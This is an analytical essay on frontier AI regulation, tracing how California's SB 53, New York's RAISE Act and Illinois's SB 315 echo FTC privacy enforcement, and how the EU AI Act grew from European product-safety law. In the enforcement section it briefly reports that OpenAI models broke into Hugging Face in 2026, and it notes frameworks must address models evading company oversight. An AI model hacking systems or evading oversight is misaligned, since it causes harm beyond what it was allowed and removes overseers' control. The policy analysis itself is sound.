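Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive" practices in 1938, and for decades the agency used its deception authority mainly against misleading advertisements. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. When websites began collecting personal data, the agency had no general privacy law to enforce. But if a site promised to keep data private and then sold it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, as it would a false advertisement.

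The FTC announced its first internet privacy case in 1998, against GeoCities, which hosted home pages for about two million members. GeoCities told new members it would not release the optional details they provided, such as income, education and marital status, without their permission. The FTC alleged that it had passed them to marketers anyway. GeoCities settled without paying a fine and agreed to post a clear notice of what it collected and who received it, which the FTC could then also enforce.

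A company generally faces fines only for a second offense. The FTC usually settles a deception case with an order that lasts 20 years, and it can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it.

The FTC found it harder to act against a site without a privacy policy, because the site had made no promise to break. In 1998 the agency found that only 14% of commercial sites disclosed anything about how they handled personal data. By 2000 the figure was 88%, although no general law required disclosure. The content of the policies improved much less. Only about a fifth of the sites that collected personal data met, even in part, all four of the agency's standards: notice, some choice over how the site used the data, access to one's own data, and security. The commissioners voted three to two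 to ask Congress for a law, but Congress did not pass one.

California made privacy policies compulsory in 2003 through a law written by Joe Simitian, who had carried the companion to the breach notification bill a year earlier. Since July 2004, a commercial website that collects personal information from Californians has had to post a privacy policy conspicuously and comply with it. The policy must list the kinds of data the site collects and the kinds of outside parties that may receive it. Nearly every large site has visitors from California, so the law in effect applied nationwide.

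The law does not limit what a site may collect or share. A shoe shop that wants to sell its customers' purchase histories can comply by writing that it "may share information with partners". Few customers will notice, since reading the policy of every site they visit would take more than 200 hours a year, according to a 2008 estimate by the researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor. The shop's lawyers therefore have good reason to ask for broad permissions in vague language that would be hard to violate.

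### A common law of settlements

Nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have decided very few of them. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog observed that privacy lawyers study these settlements much as other lawyers study precedents, to find out what the agency will tolerate. They argued that the settlements had become the equivalent of common law, the law that judges make case by case. They also thought the FTC had begun to look beyond companies' literal promises to what consumers reasonably expect, and to treat poor data security as unfair whatever a company's policy promised.

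*Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, an essay from the University of Iowa, accepts the comparison with common law but argues that working case by case gradually closes off an agency's policy options, because each new action has to fit the earlier ones. The essay suggests that the FTC's authority over deception may be more constrained by past cases than its authority over unfair practices, because it has used the deception authority in many more cases. Political opposition has limited its use of the unfairness authority, which leaves more room for far-reaching action when commissioners want it. The careful legal work that gave the FTC its legitimacy may therefore limit it to small reforms.

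The history fits this account. In 1980, after the FTC had proposed restricting television advertising to children, Congress curbed the agency's use of unfairness, and in 1994 it wrote a demanding test for unfairness into the statute. But deception cases may also dominate because they are easier to prove. The FTC only has to compare a company's statement with its conduct, while proving unfairness requires showing a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. If that is why the agency prefers deception cases, the preference is sensible and is not lock-in in the strict sense.

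Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete models that a company built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to the agency, Everalbum had misled users about when face recognition was switched on and had kept photos it had promised to delete. The company had to delete both the photos and the models it had developed with them; deleting only the photos would have left it with most of what it had gained.

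The remedy was new, but it rested on the old legal theory of a broken promise about data. The FTC could not have used that theory against a dangerous model whose developer had obtained all its data honestly. The agency came closer to regulating a model's effects in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete its models and stop using the technology for five years. According to the essay, such moves became possible only under a new commissioner, which also means that later commissioners can abandon them.

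### SB 1047, the bill with a fixed standard

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law gave companies much less discretion. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, ensure it could be shut down completely, and publish a safety protocol. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, even if the company's own protocol allowed the release. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

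If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters, and that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome at the time.

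According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialized ones were just as dangerous. He also commissioned a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and evaluations by outsiders.

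### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill before it became law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines frontier developers as those who have trained or started to train a model above a threshold of computing power. It classes them as "large" if their annual revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. All frontier developers must publish a short report of basic facts about each new model they release, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made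 in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

Large developers must also publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around the company's oversight. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe and justify the redactions.

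The statute sets the topics a framework must cover but not how safe a model has to be. A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue might promise in its framework that independent biologists will test whether every new model can help someone make pathogens, and that it will not release a model that fails. If the developer then skips the tests because a rival is about to launch a competing product, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, even if the model never harms anyone.

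If the framework had promised only to "consider" outside testing, there would be no violation. The company could also have removed the promise before the release. It must review the framework at least once a year but can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public might learn of the change only after the model was in use.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million each. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law forbids smaller frontier developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section does not apply to them. The state would have to rely on other laws, such as its general ban on unfair business practices, to act against such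 statements.

Employees can compare a company's conduct with its framework more easily than outsiders can. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this. If she shows in court that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform its directors every quarter.

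But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the billing system who came across falsified test results would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The word "illusion" is a little strong, because the act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, including people who report violations of SB 53. Other employees mainly lose the special internal channel and the guarantee that the company will tell them about their rights.

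### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The original version prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that the state could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that companies would have had to publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

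Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one based on SB 53, a change that Mahoney and Thelen would call displacement. The new text dropped the ban on risky deployments and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

New York clearly copied from California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats the California legislature's finding that AI could help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention", though wildfires are a much smaller problem in New York. Both legislatures also praised their state's "remarkable public and private universities", and both laws list the same ten subjects for a framework in the same order. New York made one small but useful change. A framework in California must describe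 how the company "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it.

New York also gave its regulator more power than California did. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and can issue rules to implement the act, a broad power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. Large developers must tell the office who owns them before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and they must pay its running costs. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has no whistleblower section because the legislature removed the one in the original bill.

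Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template", but Illinois kept the yearly outside audit that the other two states had considered and dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report material departures from the act's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. That version also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while CSIS lists 15 days.

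Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois act takes effect at the start of 2027 but does not require company audits until 2028. A company that trains its most capable model in 2027 could therefore release it before any auditor has examined how the company works.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
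| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | No, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | As in SB 53 | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

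Companies still control the standard they are audited against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors confirm whether a company complies with its own commitments, but not whether those commitments are adequate. In the invented case above, an auditor would have caught the missing biology tests, but could not have objected if the company had never promised any.

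### What nine frameworks share

CSIS compared the four measures in the table with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a proposal by Anthropic, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed in May 2024. All nine documents call for companies to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the dangers of their models and act to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal require security measures against theft or tampering. Most include some protection for whistleblowers.

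The stricter ideas were less widely adopted. None of the newer state bills included SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which European legislators had never considered either. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. They also dropped a provision in an early version that would have let the attorney general propose, subject to the legislature's approval, extending the bill to smaller but dangerous developers. Few of the documents require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the framework. The EU code calls for outside evaluation but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company cannot find qualified experts.

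CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward it. New York gave up a stricter text that its legislature had already passed, which is good evidence that SB 53 made a difference. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

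But this is not yet lock-in in the strict sense, because the template made it easy to pass a similar law without preventing a legislature from passing a stricter one. A company can reuse its California framework in New York, which is an advantage of matching laws and one of Pierson's coordination effects. Hochul had also complained that the original bill was not specific enough. Illinois started from the same text nine months after Newsom signed it and added an audit requirement. The NYU center reports that Illinois did this despite fierce lobbying by technology companies, though Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the opponents.

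### Did the idea come from privacy policies?

SB 53 closely resembles privacy law. In both fields, companies first published their own rules voluntarily, and California later required them to publish their rules and prohibited them from breaking them. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, much as the FTC does. California's privacy-policy law and SB 53 are in the same division of the Business and Professions Code, and both require companies to publish the document "conspicuously". But American consumer law often uses that word, so it is little evidence of where the drafters found the idea.

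The drafters left better evidence of borrowing from developers' voluntary safety frameworks than from privacy policies, which neither legislature's findings mention. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's findings repeat this in almost the same words. Anthropic had published the first well-known framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Companies then made similar promises to governments in Seoul.

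CSIS describes the result as coevolution, in which lawmakers and companies shaped each other's rules. Anthropic offered its proposal to legislators while they were debating the main state bills. Like Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was involved in both the US and Europe. He co-wrote the report Newsom had commissioned and was vice chair of a working group on the EU code.

The European code also helps test whether privacy law determined the choice. In Europe, the GDPR itself sets out what a company may do with personal data, and a company can't escape those rules by writing a more permissive policy. Yet the EU code asks AI developers for much the same document as SB 53. Since Europe made the same choice without the American habit of building privacy law on companies' own policies, that habit is unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because the same companies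 influenced both texts, but it supports CSIS's explanation more than descent from privacy policies.

Privacy law may have influenced how American states enforce frontier safety frameworks. State attorneys general had spent two decades suing companies for breaking their privacy promises, and a statute that requires a company to follow its own published framework gives them a familiar kind of case. No drafter appears to have given this as a reason, so this is a plausible guess.

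### Disclosure first

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody knew in 2025 which precautions worked. To ban models that are too good at virology, a legislature has to set a threshold, and the tests used to measure that skill change quickly. Published frameworks let researchers and officials compare several approaches before the state makes one compulsory. A company can also revise its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

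Disclosure also requires little extra work. The leading companies already had frameworks, and SB 53 lets them include the required information about a new model in the technical report they would publish anyway. This light burden made the law politically possible. Newsom vetoed a bill with a fixed standard and signed one that relied on publication, and New York's stricter text did not become law either. Supporters can fairly argue that the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was no frontier law.

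The objection is that a company that writes its own standard can choose an easy one. CSIS cites several outside assessments of companies' promises. SaferAI gave the best company 34% for its risk management and rated all of them weak or very weak. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. These assessments depend on what the reviewers consider good practice, and they mostly describe companies before the state laws applied. But they show how much discretion companies have under a law that enforces whatever they have written.

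A binding framework could discourage ambitious promises. A company that commits itself to strict limits risks a penalty if it misses them, while a rival that promises less avoids that risk. The same incentive has shaped how lawyers write privacy policies. The pressure might be weaker for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, and their frameworks are read by experts, governments and large customers, whereas almost nobody reads an ordinary shop's privacy policy.

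In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave only selected organizations access. The decision was consistent with the Seoul commitments, in which companies had pledged to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold the model, and that another company might have released one like it. Under SB 53, Anthropic could have faced penalties for releasing Mythos only if the release had violated the company's own framework.

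The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced by a state senator in February 2026, would reward publication even more. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Disclosure would become a safe harbor, as compliance with takedown notices is under section 512 of copyright law. But section 512 at least requires a website to remove the infringing material, whereas a developer could qualify with a weak protocol.

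The argument for learning depends on whether legislators use what they learn, and in privacy they mostly did not. The FTC knew by 2000 that nearly every site had a privacy policy and that few met the agency's standards, yet Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. California has moved faster with AI. By November 2026, Governor Newsom had signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

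### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about how to interpret a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods. A court settling such a dispute would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote and can revise.

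OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the company in August and served it with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Wiener has called that a mistake.

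On November 15 Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The charge of misleading the public resembles the FTC's case against GeoCities, since it concerns the difference between what a company says and what it does. Endangering the public is a broader charge, because a company can do that without having promised anything. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly judges will read a framework.

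Three days after the lawsuit, Newsom's administration published recommendations that would restore much of SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors. The proposals are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will have to decide whether to adopt them.

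## European product safety law and the AI Act

The EU regulates the uses of AI it considers most sensitive by the method it already applied to toasters, toys and machinery. The law sets general safety requirements, and the manufacturer must show that a product meets them before selling it. This method dates from a 1973 directive on electrical equipment. California, by contrast, lets frontier developers write their own safety standards.

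### From electrical hazards to a general method

In the early 1970s each member state of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had its own product safety rules, and a company that wanted to sell in several countries had to meet each country's rules. One elevator manufacturer put the extra cost at 8 to 10% of its production costs, according to the European Commission's *A New Community Standards Policy* (1990). The Community first tried to replace the national rules with detailed European ones, but governments took so long to agree on them that the technology had sometimes changed in the meantime.

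The Low Voltage Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 19 February 1973 on the harmonization of the laws* (1973), avoided this problem by leaving out most of the detail. It covers equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current, such as household appliances and power tools, and its safety objectives take up about a page. Equipment may not endanger "persons, domestic animals or property" when properly installed, maintained and used. National standards bodies jointly agree on the technical details, and authorities must treat equipment that meets those standards as safe.

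*“Traditional” Harmonisation Policy, European Consumer Protection Programmes and the New Approach* (Falke and Joerges, 1991) reports that for years people in governments and the Commission regarded this arrangement as an "original sin" that nobody should repeat. By 1982, however, the Commission was announcing that it would extend the method to other industries. In May 1985 the member governments endorsed it as the "New Approach" to product law.

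The New Approach almost certainly grew out of the 1973 directive on electrical equipment. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) describes electrical equipment as the only area that already had a directive of this type. Under its general clause for future directives, products may not endanger "persons, domestic animals or goods" when properly installed, maintained and used. The 1973 directive also mentions domestic animals, a detail that drafters working independently would be unlikely to include. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards* also traces the resolution to experience with the 1973 directive.

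This was a deliberate choice after twelve years of experience, so it looks more like reusing a procedure that worked than like lock-in. But Falke and Joerges warned that the experience would transfer only in part, because electrical engineers had been agreeing on standards for decades. In 1986 the European electrical standards body, CENELEC, had 501 standards, while CEN, its counterpart for nearly all other industries, had 159. The governments had set three conditions for using the method elsewhere: legislators had to be able to separate essential requirements from manufacturing details, the field had to be suitable for standards, and the products had to be similar enough to share the same requirements.

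In 2008 the EU adopted the New Legislative Framework, which turned the New Approach into a template for further laws. One of its two main acts covers market surveillance and the accreditation of testing bodies. The other provides standard definitions, duties and assessment procedures for legislators to insert into new product laws. The European Commission (2024) lists "Reinforcing the New Approach" among the framework's aims.

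By then the general method had also changed the Low Voltage Directive, the law it came from. The directive did not originally require a CE mark, the two letters now found on most electrical goods in Europe. A 1993 amendment added that requirement, along with a standard assessment procedure.

A recital of the AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, names both 2008 acts and a later regulation on market surveillance as the framework that the Act's rules on high-risk AI should follow. The drafters therefore took their model from the 2008 acts and may not have thought about electrical equipment at all.

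Officials also had a legal reason to choose product law. The EU's treaties give it a broad power to remove obstacles to trade between member states, but no general power over dangerous technologies. The European Parliament and Council (2024) state in the first recital that the act's purpose is to improve "the functioning of the internal market". The 1973 directive rested on an earlier version of the same power. Product law would therefore have been an obvious choice for AI even if officials had felt no attachment to it.

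### How a toaster gets its CE mark

The law sets essential requirements, which describe a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. A toaster, for example, must protect its users from electric shock. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, which are private organizations, to turn these requirements into specifications that a laboratory can test, such as how much current may leak through the casing. Their technical committees draw mostly on industry, and the Danish agency notes that they often include few representatives of governments or public interest groups.

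Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard, the authorities must presume that a toaster built to it is safe. The manufacturer may use a different design but must then prove that the toaster meets the essential requirements. According to the Danish agency, proving this is so burdensome that distributors often reject products that don't follow the standard, which makes a voluntary standard close to compulsory.

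Before selling the toaster, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, checking the product and its paperwork against the law. Some riskier products need an outside testing company, called a notified body. For a toaster, the manufacturer does this itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The mark is therefore the manufacturer's own statement, although many shoppers probably take it for official approval. National market surveillance authorities can later test toasters on sale, demand the paperwork and order unsafe ones off the market.

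### A hiring tool under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and applies the product safety method to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as machines and medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, such as choosing job applicants, grading students or assessing people's creditworthiness.

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells a program that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain wants to use it to hire cashiers. The software company must identify how the program could harm applicants and reduce those risks. It must use suitable training data, check the data for bias, and keep technical documentation. It must design the program to log its operation and let a recruiter overrule it. It must also make the program appropriately accurate and protect it against tampering.

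No outsider has to check any of this before the sale. The company assesses its own compliance, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database. If the program later turns out to rank women lower because most cashiers promoted in the past were men, the company has to correct it. It may also have to report the problem as a serious incident, because the act defines that term to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A national authority can order the program off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

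The supermarket chain must itself follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the program and tell applicants that the program is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain the program's role in the decision and can complain to the authority, but the act gives her no right to compensation.

A program that ranks job applicants fits the product model well in some respects. It has one purpose, its maker knows that purpose, and testers can compare its rankings with past hiring decisions. But fairness is harder to put into a standard than electrical insulation. If the program shortlists men and women at different rates, somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and an engineering committee has no special authority to do so.

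The EU had met similar difficulties with physical products. By 2002, according to the Danish agency, disputes over health and the environment had mainly affected two of the 26 product areas under the New Approach, toys and packaging. The worry about toys was low-level exposure to chemicals, whose effects were hard to trace to one object. Packaging required tradeoffs between kinds of environmental damage, which looked technical but often needed a political decision. Discrimination by a hiring program is also hard to trace, because an applicant rarely learns why she was rejected, and it involves similar tradeoffs. Still, the agency's figures show that the method had spread well beyond electrical goods without much trouble.

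### Models without a fixed purpose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the AI Act, called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies". But the draft relied on each system having an intended purpose to determine whether it was high-risk. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write a children's story, fix a computer program or rank job applications.

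A company that makes a general-purpose AI model can't list everything people will do with it, so it can't assess the risks of each use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test of a single-purpose system has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and that other testers can repeat it. Testers of general-purpose models measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often a poor guide to how the model will do on a real task.

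Unlike a toaster, which leaves the factory in its final form, a model can also change after its release. Another company can train it further on its own data without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may never learn of the change. If the Lyon company had built its hiring program on someone else's model, it would be responsible for bias in training data it had never seen. Thousands of other companies might be using the same model for unrelated purposes.

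The member governments, acting through the Council, first tried to extend the existing design to general-purpose AI. Under their position of December 2022, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use had to meet the high-risk requirements. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that a provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. That rule would have done little about a model that millions of people use however they like, though it might suit a product such as a toaster, whose maker can reasonably tell people not to use it near water.

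Kretschmer and colleagues attribute the new categories to the "ChatGPT frenzy". That can't explain the Council's version, because governments adopted it six days after ChatGPT appeared and had been discussing such rules since the previous year. It better explains the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which went further and proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used them.

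In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on general-purpose AI models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal on December 9, according to European Sources Online. The deal kept the binding duties but let companies demonstrate compliance through a code of practice. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

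A second set of duties covers models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The act presumes this risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The developer must evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

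| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings it under the rules | A listed purpose, or a role as a safety component | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision |
| Usual way to show compliance | Harmonized standards, often with self-assessment | Code of Practice, until harmonized standards exist |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | European Commission |
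| Maximum fine for most violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| When the rules start | December 2027 for listed purposes, August 2028 for products | Duties in August 2025, Commission's powers in August 2026 |

The tier added for general-purpose models is the best evidence in this history against lock-in. The inherited design suited those models badly, and legislators supplemented it before the act became law, even though the Commission had built its proposal around the old method and three of the largest member states resisted. The rules for high-risk systems stayed in place, so this is another case of layering.

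### How much of the product model remains

The new tier still has the structure of product law. It applies when a developer places a model on the European market. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, works much like a technical standard for toasters. A company may ignore it but must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Once harmonized standards exist for these models, companies that follow them will get the same presumption of compliance as toaster makers.

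Kretschmer and colleagues object to the product model itself. It works backward from each possible harm to a precaution, which they argue becomes hopelessly complicated when a technology has so many uses. They criticize the requirement in the Commission's draft that training data be "free of errors and complete", which no real dataset is. They also criticize the draft's reliance on human oversight, because a person can't check millions of decisions and may react too slowly to stop a bad one. They would put more weight on liability, so that a developer whose system broke the law would have to know what data went into it and how to retrain it.

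Legislators answered the first objection by requiring such data only "to the best extent possible". The point about oversight still applies to fast or large systems, although a recruiter choosing among twenty shortlisted cashiers has time to read the applications. Liability law has made less progress. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. A revised product liability law covers software, but it mainly compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for an applicant whom a program rejected because of her sex.

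Wang and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They want regulators to focus on particular uses of AI, as the original draft did, and consider general-purpose models a poor target. They argue that rules for models themselves have to rely on technical measures like computing power, which are only loosely related to any particular harm, so the rules become broad but shallow. Their argument is convincing for hiring, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the system, but less so for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that ability is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a crude measure of that danger, but it is mainly used to decide which models need a closer look.

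### Late standards and new powers

The part of the AI Act inherited from product safety law has been slower to take effect than the rest. The rules for the Lyon company's hiring program were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2023 the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies named in the 1985 resolution, for standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules. According to its recitals, the late standards and member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

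The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems with a listed purpose and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until the rules apply, an applicant rejected by the hiring program must rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection. The omnibus also narrowed the category of safety components to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, and added a ban on nudification apps.

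In principle, the delay should not have been necessary, because the 1985 resolution called for essential requirements precise enough for certifiers to apply "in the absence of standards". A 1994 directive on nickel in consumer products instead made its limits depend on standard test methods, and according to the Danish agency it took more than five years to come into force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a similar arrangement for AI, under which the duties would start once standards or other guidance were ready, and by the dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so a further delay by the standards bodies will not by itself postpone the rules again.

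The omnibus also calls for more standards, to help companies that have to comply with both the AI Act and older product laws. This increases the EU's dependence on the process that caused the delay, even though the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. That looks more like lock-in than anything else in the act's history. But the alternative may not have been better, since Commission officials might have taken just as long to decide how to measure bias in a hiring program.

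By contrast, the rules for general-purpose models started on schedule. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code of Practice in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and finished about two months late. Their task was easier because the code covers a few large companies and leaves many details to each company's safety framework. Even so, this approach produced usable rules sooner than the usual standards process.

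Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2, 2025, but nobody could fine them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, order its withdrawal or recall, and fine the developer. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

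Only the Commission holds these powers, so 27 national authorities do not each judge the same model. The omnibus extended the powers to many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and made the Commission's AI Office a market surveillance authority for those systems. The omnibus's recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, whom the Commission still has to fund.

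Recall works less well for AI models than for household appliances. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off access within minutes, but if it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model, and ordering the developer to recall it won't retrieve those copies. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under its new powers, though it reportedly plans to open its first formal investigations soon.

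## China's algorithm registry and the rules built on it

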